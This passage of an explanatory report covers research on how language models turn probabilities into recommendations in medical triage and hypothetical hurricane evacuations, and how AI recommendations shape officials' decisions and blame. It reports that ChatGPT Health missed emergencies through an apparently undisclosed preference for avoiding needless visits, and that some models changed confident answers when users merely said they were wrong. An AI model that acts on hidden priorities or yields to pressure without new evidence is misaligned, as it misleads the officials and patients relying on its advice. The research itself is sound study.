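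Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the same cases to test how much of the problem came from the priorities behind the advice. They kept 576 of the 960 cases, made up of 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. Like the original test, their main analysis left out cases where the physicians weren't sure that the patient needed an emergency department at once. They asked six models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a yes or no on whether the patient should go.

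The table compares ChatGPT Health's published answers with those of other models, such as Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, that received no information about costs. A false alarm here is advice to go to the emergency department when the patient doesn't need to.

| | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed, out of 64 | False alarm rate | False alarms, out of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | 33 | about 10% | about 51 |
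| Other models | 94–100% | 0–4 | 12–28% | about 61–143 |

A system's *operating point* is its mix of misses and false alarms. Lowering the threshold shifts the mix towards fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

All the models, including GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on, ranked the patients well. If you picked one emergency and one other patient at random, a model would give the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's poor record came from an unstated preference for avoiding needless visits.

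Whether the record is poor depends only slightly on how bad each kind of error is. A model at the bad end of both ranges would miss 4 emergencies and raise 143 false alarms, which is 29 fewer misses and 92 more false alarms than ChatGPT Health. Anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless visit should prefer that model.

At the same false alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. Weighing misses and false alarms differently can't explain this part of the gap, because that only trades one error for the other. ChatGPT Health may have weighed the two errors inconsistently from case to case. The researchers could not find out, because the version in the original test is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. They also asked their models for a yes or no,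 whereas ChatGPT Health had to choose among four levels.

### Four descriptions behind 64 emergencies

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that all 64 emergencies come from four descriptions, each in 16 versions. Two describe asthma attacks and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. This is much weaker evidence than 64 different patients would provide. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies when given the basic version of each description.

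They also found that the form of the answer affects the number of misses. Six recent models missed 17% of these emergencies when they answered the original prompt by choosing a level, and 50% when patients described the same cases in their own words and the models replied freely. All the extra misses were advice to be seen the same day, which the graders placed one level below going immediately. Many free replies also told the patient to check something first and to go to hospital if the result was bad. The effect was reversed in a separate experiment with another asthma description, where GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies but chose the emergency level only 4 times out of 25 when it had to pick a letter.

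This partly supports OpenAI, which told the medical magazine Pulse that the test did not reflect how people typically use the service. It also matters for future tests of evacuation advice, because a chatbot might tell a mayor to get the buses ready now and order the evacuation if the next forecast is worse. Whether that is a miss depends on how long the roads take to clear, and a grader who must choose between "evacuate" and "don't evacuate" would lose this information.

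### What happens when the prompt states the costs

Yamin and colleagues next told the models how bad each error was, using seven ratios that ranged from a missed emergency being a hundredth as bad as an unnecessary visit to its being a hundred times as bad. One prompt gave a missed emergency a cost of 10 and an unnecessary visit a cost of 1, and asked for the decision with the lowest expected cost. When a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. In a larger set of 1,248 cases, which included the doubtful ones, the share rose by roughly 30% and false alarms increased slightly.

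Other models didn't always adjust their advice so well to how bad the prompt said each error was. GPT-5.4 did so closely at every setting. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so only when they used *reasoning*, text that a model generates to work through a problem before answering. Without it, they kept recommending emergency care at low probabilities, however bad the prompt said a needless visit was. The two Claude models moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. Suppose a county tells a model that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a threshold of about 1%. If the model acts as if the ratio were 30, its threshold is about 3%, and it advises staying put at a 2% chance, against the county's instructions.

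Stating a threshold instead of the costs gave similar results. Models given neither still had a threshold. Across the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting, this inferred default ranged from moderately to strongly favouring needless visits over missed emergencies. According to the study, a clinician could not easily have predicted it. If a supplier replaces a model or turns down its reasoning to save money, the threshold behind its advice may change without anyone deciding that it should.

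Weighing the two kinds of error correctly would still not be enough, because most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, although they ranked the patients well. The researchers suggest that a hospital collect cases its own doctors have reviewed and use them to find the probability threshold that gives the least harmful mix of errors. Suppose a beach model gives a 30% chance of unsafe water on days when the water turns out to be unsafe 10% of the time. A manager who wants to close the beach when the true risk reaches 10% should then close it when the model's estimate reaches 30%. This correction works only if the model's errors stay the same. It also takes many past cases, which a county preparing for hurricanes won't have.

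Adding a good probability to the prompt can also make a model less willing to defer a decision. In Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis study, some models deferred almost every time when the prompt contained no probability. When the researchers supplied one, the models became more decisive and acted as if the penalty for deferring had increased, although nobody had mentioned a penalty. The models' decisions also fitted the probabilities much better. With the true probability in the prompt, one inferred set of penalties explained 99% of GPT-5's decisions at its high reasoning setting, up from 75%. So an official who pastes a 12% forecast into a chatbot may also change how it weighs the options.

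### Small models that contradict themselves

An agency can't always use the largest models. It may have to keep its data on its own computers, or need a system that works when a storm cuts the internet connection. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from finance, medicine, education and other fields. For each case, the study kept the evidence the same and varied the costs and how they were described, for example as an insurance policy, a bet or a choice about whether to intervene.

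In one case, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses, and the question is whether to offer support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so support is worth offering when the chance of dropping out is above about 9%. If a model puts that chance at 60% and then recommends doing nothing, its advice is inconsistent with its own estimate.

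When the untrained models answered straight away, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Random choices would contradict it about half the time. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones when answering this way. Asking the models to work through the problem step by step cut the share of contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the smaller ones still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions, even with a worked example to follow.

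When the models answered straight away, mentioning stakes in the prompt also shifted their probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points beyond the normal variation between repeated answers. The chance that a student drops out doesn't depend on what support costs, so this shift is an error. In the invented county, a shift of that size could raise the estimated chance of a strike from 5% to 21% when the official mentioned the $20 million at risk, and the advice would change from staying put to evacuating.

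The models were also bad at noticing that a cost was missing. In half of the questions, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as how many minutes the intervention would take. The models had to say which costs were missing, if any. Without step-by-step work or an example, they were right only 11% to 43% of the time, while always answering "nothing is missing" would have been right half the time. These results suggest that a small model asked only "should we evacuate?" will usually make a recommendation even though it hasn't been given the costs.

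The researchers then *fine-tuned* the models, training them further on examples that paired the probability each model had given earlier with the action that followed from it at the stated costs. This training taught the step from probability to action and did not try to improve the probability. Afterwards, the smallest Gemma model identified missing costs 85% of the time, and the other five models did so at least 93% of the time. The best system used two fine-tuned versions of a model. One checked that both costs were given and, if they were, the other made the decision. For five of the six models, this system was right on 88% to 99% of questions, counting both the check and the decision.

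The training worked nearly as well on subjects the models hadn't seen, but less well on new ways of describing the costs. If a whole type of description was missing from the training, models that answered straight away still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Three of the models trained to work step by step did worse on such descriptions than they had without training. The training also can't make a model accurate. A model that gives every storm a 50% chance and always recommends evacuating is consistent at a 10% threshold, but its advice is useless because it doesn't distinguish dangerous storms from harmless ones.

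A similar gap appears when a model acts for itself. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a small model find its way through a simple maze. In three of its failures, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then tried to walk through the wall. Reasoning made its moves fit its estimates better, although the estimates became less precise.

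### Do the strongest models have the same problem?

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that the effects of wording largely disappear in the strongest models. They asked nine models whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment will turn out. For each case, they asked for a probability and a decision, each in several ways.

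Some decisions posed the same problem in three forms. For example, a model could be told to act if the probability was above 10%, told that a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won nine points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. All three imply a threshold of 10%, the same as the invented county's. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three forms, and often bet only at a higher probability. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, came closest to the stated thresholds in all three forms.

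They also tried to predict each model's decisions from a single number per case, inferred from its other answers. This worked well for the strongest models. In the best of them, the answer to one plain question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. This supports the use of inferred cost ratios, which depend on a stated probability being a fair guide to what drives the decision.

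The stated probability can still vary from one conversation to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models of different ability reason about the same case several times, and about half of the variation in the models' probabilities came from the line of reasoning they happened to produce. One official might get 8% and another 13% for the same storm, which would lead to opposite decisions in the invented county. Asking several times and averaging the answers would reduce this problem.

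Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found less consistency between models' probabilities and their decisions. They asked seven models for the probabilities of future events, then had them bet on the same events at odds from Metaculus. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the odds imply 50%. The models bet on the side their own probabilities favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the wrong side. Six of the seven always chose the right side when betting on a fair coin toss, so most could do the arithmetic.

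They also tested how models respond when a user tells them they are wrong. A consistent model would keep the answers it is confident about and change the others more readily. The models did this only moderately well, and sometimes changed a confident answer or kept a doubtful one. If a mayor who doesn't want to evacuate in the tourist season tells the chatbot it is mistaken, its advice might therefore change even though the mayor has offered no new evidence about the storm.

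The age of the models probably explains much of the disagreement. The strongest models Pal and colleagues tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now well out of date. In the triage study, newer models' decisions generally matched their own probabilities, combined with one inferred cost ratio, in 80% to 100% of cases. Pal and colleagues' other main finding may last longer. Well-calibrated models were hardly more likely than badly calibrated ones to act on their probabilities (average correlation 0.17). A good score in a forecasting contest therefore doesn't show that a model's recommendations match its forecasts, and a buyer should test both. The evidence on strong models also has gaps. Smolin and Wilder used single questions, while an official is likely to have a conversation. Wilder is also an author of the triage, diagnosis and small-model studies, so it would help if an independent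 group repeated them.

### What a county would get from a chatbot

No published study appears to have inferred cost ratios from a language model's advice on evacuations. *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (2026) is related, but it uses a language model to simulate how 704 pedestrians might flee a threat in a public square, not to advise an official on when to tell people to leave.

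The ratios from the triage study probably don't apply to evacuations. A needless trip to hospital mostly affects one patient, while a needless evacuation can disrupt 100,000 people, and a model may have learned different degrees of caution from medical writing and from writing about disasters. The general finding is more likely to apply. A model that answers "evacuate" for some storms and "stay put" for others is applying a threshold, even if nobody has told it how bad each kind of error would be.

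An emergency manager could measure that threshold before the hurricane season by writing 40 or so descriptions of storms, from harmless to very dangerous, and asking the model for the chance of a strike and for advice in separate conversations. Suppose the advice switches at 30%. That implies a miss is only about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, while the county's figure is 9. The model will advise staying put at a 20% chance of a strike, even though the county should evacuate. If the advice switches at 3%, it implies a miss is about 32 times as bad, and the model will advise evacuating at a 6% chance, even though the county should stay put. The manager could add the county's costs to the prompt and repeat the test to check whether the switch moves to about 10%.

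A model may calculate the wrong threshold if the wording of those costs is unclear. The manager might write that an evacuation costs $2 million and that a strike on an unprepared county costs $20 million. These are the weather economists' C and L, so the threshold is 2/20, or 10%. A model that mistook them for the costs of a false alarm and a miss would calculate 2/22, or about 9%, which makes little difference. The error is larger for the rushed evacuation that costs $3 million and averts $10 million. The threshold there is 30%, but the model would calculate 3/13, or about 23%, and would wrongly recommend evacuating at a 25% chance of a strike.

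Asking the chatbot how sure it is would not reveal such mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to judge the urgency of 112 psychiatric cases and rate their confidence. They rated it "high" 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 cases where they underrated an emergency. The manager needs to know the chance of a strike, but a rating like this describes confidence in the answer, which can be high when the answer is "stay put" and the chance of a strike is 12%.

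A chatbot may also avoid the question by telling the user to follow local officials' instructions, which doesn't help an official who has to issue them. This resembles the deferrals in the diagnosis study. For a county that needs 30 hours to clear its roads, deferring is a decision to wait, so the prompt should include the consequences of waiting as well as those of a false alarm and a miss.

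## Does an AI recommendation shield an official from blame?

A mayor who wrongly follows an AI recommendation can say that the AI was wrong too, while one who overrides a recommendation that turns out to be right has to explain why. If mayors expect this, a recommendation changes how much blame they expect after a false alarm or a miss, and so how likely danger must be before they act.

### A penalty for overriding the AI

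*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who bears the same losses as the public, plus a penalty for any error made by overriding the recommendation. The penalty might be an audit, a lawsuit or public criticism. The decision-maker faces no extra penalty for following a recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

In the invented county, a false alarm costs $2 million, a miss costs $18 million and the threshold is 10%. Suppose the mayor thinks the penalty would be as bad as losing another $10 million. That adds $10 million to the cost of a miss if the AI recommends evacuating, or to the cost of a false alarm if it recommends staying put.

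| AI's recommendation | False alarm, as the mayor sees it | Miss, as the mayor sees it | Mayor's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 18 | 2/20 = 10% |
| Evacuate | 2 | 28 | 2/30 ≈ 7% |
| Stay put | 12 | 18 | 12/30 = 40% |

A mayor who believes the chance of a strike is 20% will therefore follow the AI's recommendation, whether it is to evacuate or to stay put. At 20%, staying put costs the county $2 million more on average than evacuating, so when the AI recommends staying put, the penalty for overriding it costs the public an average of $2 million.

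The same penalty of 10 moves the threshold by 3 percentage points in one direction and 30 in the other, because it is small next to the loss from a miss and large next to the loss from a false alarm. So in a county that fears misses most, an AI's reassurance can distort the mayor's decision much more than its warnings can.

But the two penalties need not be equal. McLaughlin and Spiess show that their model also follows from *loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A mayor who compares each outcome with what would have happened by following the AI will feel an error as a loss if it came from overriding the AI. The penalty is then proportional to the cost of the error. If losses feel twice as bad as gains, the penalties are 2 for a false alarm and 18 for a miss, and the thresholds are about 5% and 18%. The mayor who puts the risk at 20% would then evacuate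 whatever the AI recommended.

These examples keep the mayor's belief at 20% whatever the AI recommends, but a recommendation is also evidence. If an AI with a good record recommends staying put, the mayor might reasonably lower that belief to 15%. The mayor would still evacuate without a penalty, since 15% is above the 10% threshold, but would stay put with the penalty of 10. Using the recommendation as evidence improves decisions on average, while the change in threshold makes them worse for the public. Someone who sees only that the mayor followed the AI can't tell whether the evidence or the penalty was the reason.

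If the penalty for overriding an AI is large enough, its recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose 100 storms approach a county over many years and 20 strike. An experienced emergency manager working alone would miss 2 and order 30 needless evacuations, and these errors would cost $96 million. The AI would miss 6 and recommend 20 needless evacuations, which would cost $148 million. A manager too afraid to override the AI would make the same errors and cost the county an extra $52 million. A manager who feared no penalty could combine the AI's advice with their own judgment and do at least as well as they would alone. McLaughlin and Spiess propose, as one remedy, that the AI withhold its recommendation when it is unsure.

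The penalty for wrongly overriding the AI matters most in hard decisions, when an official is unsure what will happen. An official who is certain can override the AI without risking an error or the penalty, but a mayor deciding whether to evacuate two days before a possible hurricane landfall is rarely certain.

Every override, right or wrong, might also mean trouble for the official, such as a form to fill in or an awkward call to a superior. If this is as bad as losing $1 million, the mayor's threshold is 5% when the AI recommends evacuating and 15% when it recommends staying put. In this version of the model, an official may even follow a recommendation that is certainly wrong, because the error is less bad than the trouble of overriding.

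A penalty can also help the public when the official's priorities differ from the public's. A mayor who expects blame of 6 for a false alarm and none for a miss has a threshold of 31%. If the AI recommends evacuating and the mayor expects the penalty of 10 for overriding it and then missing, the threshold falls to 8/36, or about 22%. That is closer to the county's 10%, and the mayor now evacuates at a 25% risk. This works only if the AI recommends evacuating when the county's costs justify it.

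McLaughlin and Spiess expect that in many professions, the penalty for wrongly overriding an algorithm will be heavier for one kind of error than for the other. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test against an algorithm's advice, for example, is unlikely to be sued. A needless evacuation is much more visible, so a mayor has reason to fear overriding an AI whether it advises evacuating or staying put.

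### How a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

The best field evidence that recommendations change decisions, even when they add little or no information, comes from American courts, where judges decide whether defendants must post money to leave jail before trial. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013.

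A court officer described the case to the judge by telephone and could mention the defendant's risk level. The level came from a checklist worth up to 24 points, including 7 for having another case pending. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges heard the level but not the score, and decided within a few minutes.

A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk and left the checklist unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

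Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, so if recommendations matter only as information, this one should have changed nothing. If it made releasing someone less dangerous for the judge, releases without money bail should have become more common below the 14-point cutoff and stayed the same above it.

Below the cutoff, where defendants were at low or moderate risk, the share released without money bail rose from 31% to about 46%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. But this comparison overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had apparently ignored before.

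Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff, whose scores were almost the same. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to release those just below the cutoff without money bail. The label "moderate" sounds better than "high", and fewer of the defendants below the cutoff had felony convictions. After the law, the gap grew to 12.7 points. The 6.2-point increase is about 40% of the 16% release rate just above the cutoff.

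Albright allowed for judges who had ignored the risk levels by using the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The pattern there implied that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. With this correction, the recommendation raised releases without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40%, for defendants near the cutoff. Earlier accounts gave higher figures. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works, reports a 50% increase for defendants just below the cutoff.

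### Was it cover?

Albright takes the result as evidence that the recommendation helped shield judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime after the law took effect, the judge could say that the state had recommended the release. Some of the blame "may go to the legislature", Albright told McKay. In New York City, where the state has also tried to reform bail, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

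Cover reduces what an official loses by following the AI and being wrong, whereas the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model increases what the official loses by overriding the AI and being wrong. Both push an official towards the recommendation, but an official who expects cover will want a recommendation, while one who expects only a penalty would rather not have one on record.

Judges may have had reasons other than avoiding blame to change their decisions. They may have thought they ought to do what the legislature wanted. They may have accepted the default during a hurried telephone call, although overriding it took only a few words. Or they may have felt an error made against the recommendation as a loss, without thinking of the public. Each of these motives would also produce more releases below the cutoff.

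The recommendation may also have given judges some information about risk. The label "moderate" meant that a defendant was riskier than one labelled "low", but it didn't show how often such defendants commit crimes. A judge might have taken the new law as a sign that the danger was smaller than the label suggested. Albright partly answers this objection. Among people accused of minor offences who scored zero on the checklist, releases without money bail rose by about 15 points from 66%, even though judges would already have known that these defendants were low risk.

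The law had more than a hundred sections, and one directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This would have changed the mix of defendants, so Albright left those offences out. Her data cover less than three months before the law took effect, because the checklist changed in March 2011.

There is strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but weaker evidence about why. Albright didn't observe how much blame judges expected. An earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* mentioned "reputational cover", while Albright's current abstract says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". One way to test whether fear of blame was the reason would be to compare judges who were about to face an election with those who weren't.

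The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to evacuations, because the recommendation in Kentucky encouraged the choice that judges normally avoid for fear of a visible mistake. But the result suggests that a county could change its mayor's decisions by adding the word "evacuate" or "stay" to a forecast the mayor already has.

### Does the public blame officials less?

Judges may have expected an algorithm's recommendation to protect them from blame that the public would still assign. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the public's reaction with about 2,800 Americans in 2021. Each person read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone, followed an algorithm that recommended probation, or overrode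 one that recommended prison.

Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. On a scale from 0 to 100, people blamed the judge about 9 points more for following it than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for overriding it. They also blamed the algorithm, but this didn't reduce the blame on the judge. The effects were small and did not change people's willingness to vote for the judge. In a further sample of 1,423 people in 2022, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

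The override penalty depends on the difference between 9 and 6, because an official who already has a recommendation must either follow or override it. That difference was too small to distinguish from zero. If mayors were treated like this judge, the AI would not change their thresholds.

When the judge overrode the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. Some residents may therefore blame a mayor more for overriding an AI recommendation, while others may not. Respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement also blamed the judge more for following the algorithm. This belief seemed to explain about two-thirds of the extra blame, though Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is fragile.

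Surveys have had mixed results on whether people blame authorities less when AI is involved. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made the decision or helped to make it than when people had made it alone. But *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff.

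The results may differ because one study was done in China and the other in the Netherlands, or because one asked about ordinary errors and the other about discrimination, which people may find harder to excuse. Neither study asked about an emergency. Both concern public bodies, and a mayor who orders an evacuation is easier to blame personally than a public body is.

An AI may also protect an official from blame less than a human adviser would. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank team that had made a mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly, with nothing to show which member was at fault. The team was either two people or one employee and an AI. Participants gave the employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when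 the other member was an AI, even when they imagined being that employee. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as less free to choose its actions.

Ozer and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in how much people blamed a judge advised by an algorithm and one advised by an experienced probation officer. The judge had the final say, while the bank team shared the decision, so the kind of adviser may matter less when one person is clearly in charge. An evacuation order is more like the judge's decision, so a mayor would probably not be blamed less for following an AI than for following the National Hurricane Center.

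### When jurors punish an override

Mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly for overriding an AI than for agreeing with it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Brown researcher Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 72.9% held the radiologist liable for missing a bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For cancer the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

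These jurors and Ozer and colleagues' respondents may have reacted differently because they were judging different kinds of error. A brain bleed is already on the image when the radiologist looks at it, so the AI's flag suggests that a careful person would have found it. An algorithm's recommendation of prison doesn't show that the judge could have foreseen a fatal accident. A hurricane's landfall is also uncertain, whereas contamination in a batch of food is already there to be found, like the bleed. Officials may therefore face a larger penalty for ignoring an AI's warning about food than for ignoring one about a storm.

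The jurors were more lenient when told that half of the AI's alarms were false. In that case, 48.8% held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed, about the same share as when the AI had missed it too. A county could apply this result by publishing its AI's record of false alarms before the hurricane season, so that an official who overrides the AI for good reason can cite it.

A high share of false alarms doesn't make it reasonable to ignore an alarm, since a county that evacuates whenever the risk reaches 10% should expect many of its evacuations to be needless. Jurors who excuse an official for overriding the AI because it is often wrong may be excusing a bad decision.

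According to Penn State, the same team concluded in a later study that how people assign fault depends on the context. This is also the safest reading of the experiments on judges, banks and public services.

### Managers who want an adviser to blame

*Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, reports an experiment on how people behave when an adviser could take some of the blame. The researchers asked 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast next year's sales of walking aids. Each manager received a forecast from a human marketing expert or an AI and could adjust it. The forecast was deliberately poor, so a manager who wanted to be accurate should have changed it.

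Managers earned more for better forecasts. If a forecast was more than 10% out, the imaginary company's board would question their competence and require a written explanation. Some managers would not have to explain an error, however large, if they had left the adviser's forecast unchanged.

| Adviser | Average adjustment, no way to shift blame | Average adjustment, adviser could take the blame |
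|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers made smaller corrections to the human expert's bad forecast when they could shift the blame to the expert, and there was some sign that their final forecasts became less accurate. Being able to blame the AI made no such difference. The exception applied to the AI too, so these managers passed up a guaranteed way to avoid explaining themselves. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubted whether their superiors would accept an AI as responsible.

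The exception was some managers' attitude to the AI. When they could shift blame to it, managers who felt comfortable interacting with the AI corrected its forecast by 4.48% on average, compared with 6.85% for those who felt less comfortable. The researchers treat this comfort as a sign that the AI seemed socially competent. People might therefore be more tempted to shift blame to a chat assistant that explains its advice fluently than to the simple forecasting system in this experiment.

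This evidence is thin. Only 23 managers had a human adviser who could take the blame and 33 had an AI that could, and the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The managers also risked only having to write a short explanation. Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats' Preferences for the use of AI*, are testing whether German and Swiss municipal officials see AI as a way to avoid blame. They were still collecting data in April 2026.

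### Expected blame and actual blame

Officials decide before anyone can react, so their decision threshold depends on the blame they expect. Kentucky's judges may have expected a recommendation to protect them from blame, but respondents in Ozer and colleagues' study did not blame their judge any less for having one. Both findings can be true if judges misjudge how the public will react, or if the protection comes from a source other than the public.

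An official who wrongly expects to be punished for overriding the AI harms the public for no personal benefit. If the mayor puts the risk at 20% but does not order an evacuation because of this fear, the decision costs the county $2 million on average.

An official who wrongly expects an AI recommendation to deflect blame can harm both the public and themselves. Suppose a mayor expects blame of 6 for a false alarm and 18 for a miss, and so evacuates when the chance of a hurricane strike is above 18%. The AI recommends against evacuating, and the mayor believes that citing it would remove all the blame for a miss. The threshold rises to 8/26, or about 31%, so the mayor doesn't evacuate at a 25% chance of a strike. If the hurricane comes and residents blame the mayor as usual, relying on the AI was a mistake even for a mayor who cared about blame as much as the public's losses.

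Officials have few chances to correct these expectations, because hardly any mayor will override an AI often enough to learn how people react. They may rely on memorable cases instead. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the low bail went against a risk assessment. She also quotes a school therapist on ignoring an algorithm that rates a pupil as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

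Surveys can also be wrong about actual blame, because their respondents read a short description of strangers and had nothing at stake. After a real disaster, a mayor faces bereaved families, journalists and political opponents, any of whom may discover that the mayor ignored an AI warning and make that the centre of the story. Average survey answers are a poor guide to how the angriest few will behave. The surveys suggest that most people may not share that anger, but the Milwaukee case shows that officials can still be penalised.

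The experiments also didn't test how people react when an official orders a needless evacuation after an AI has recommended staying put. That error mattered most in the county example, where fear of it led to the 40% threshold. Both experiments covered misses instead. In Ozer and colleagues' story the judge was too lenient, and in Bernstein's the radiologist overlooked an illness.

### Who issued the recommendation

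Whether a recommendation protects an official from blame may depend on who stands behind it. Kentucky's recommendation came from the state legislature, so a judge who followed it could say that elected lawmakers had made the choice. Ozer and colleagues told their respondents only that computer scientists and criminal justice experts had designed the algorithm. This difference could help explain why Kentucky judges acted as if the recommendation would protect them from blame, while the survey suggests it would not. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of recommendation directly.

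A mayor who buys an AI system from a company has a weaker excuse, because the mayor's own administration chose the supplier. But the Dutch survey suggests the company would still take some of the blame. Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that people held a public body less responsible for a discriminatory algorithm if an outside firm had developed it than if the body had developed it itself. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to buy a system instead of building one, even if its own would suit the local area better.

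An AI recommendation protects an official least from blame when it came from a chatbot the official consulted privately. Bittle reports that most emergency agencies don't permit this, so citing the chatbot would mean admitting to a second mistake. The official could still be penalized for overriding the chatbot's advice if the conversation came out later.

A legislature also has to choose its threshold in public. Before Kentucky's law, judges released about a third of defendants without money bail, although nine in ten were at low or moderate risk. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges were already doing would have applied only to scores below 4. By setting the threshold at 14, lawmakers asked judges to be much more lenient, and voters could see that choice. A company can build a similar choice into a product without stating it, as with the preferences that researchers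 inferred from language models' medical advice.

A state could do the same for hurricanes by recommending evacuation whenever the official chance of a strike passes 10%. Mayors who feared ridicule for a false alarm could then cite the law. But a single threshold wouldn't suit every place. In the invented county, evacuation becomes worthwhile at about 4% on the coast but only at about 19% inland. At a 12% chance, a mayor who rightly kept inland residents at home would be overriding the state's recommendation, and would have to explain that decision to anyone who lost a house there.

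## When do officials follow AI advice, and when do they override it?

Fear of blame, trust, habit or lack of time can lead an official to follow a recommendation they doubt. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. It causes *omission errors*, in which the official fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and *commission errors*, in which the official acts on an alarm that other evidence contradicts. Before a hurricane, an omission error can lead to a miss and a commission error to a false alarm.

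Psychologists have found automation bias in cockpits and healthcare, where people use reliable automated systems every day. Public officials have less experience with such systems and may treat them differently.

### Three experiments in the Netherlands

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people to imagine that they sat on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some read that an algorithm had produced the score, others that consultants had, and everyone read that it was 95% accurate.

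The teacher with the lowest score always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, while another teacher had a negative one. Anyone who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher was therefore following the score rather than the written evaluations.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
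| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The small differences among citizens could be due to chance, while the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that there was no automation bias, by which they mean following an algorithm more readily than a human expert. About one citizen in ten still followed the algorithm against the written evaluation. The experiment had no correct answer, so it can't show that these people were wrong, and anyone who believed the 95% figure had a reason to trust the score.

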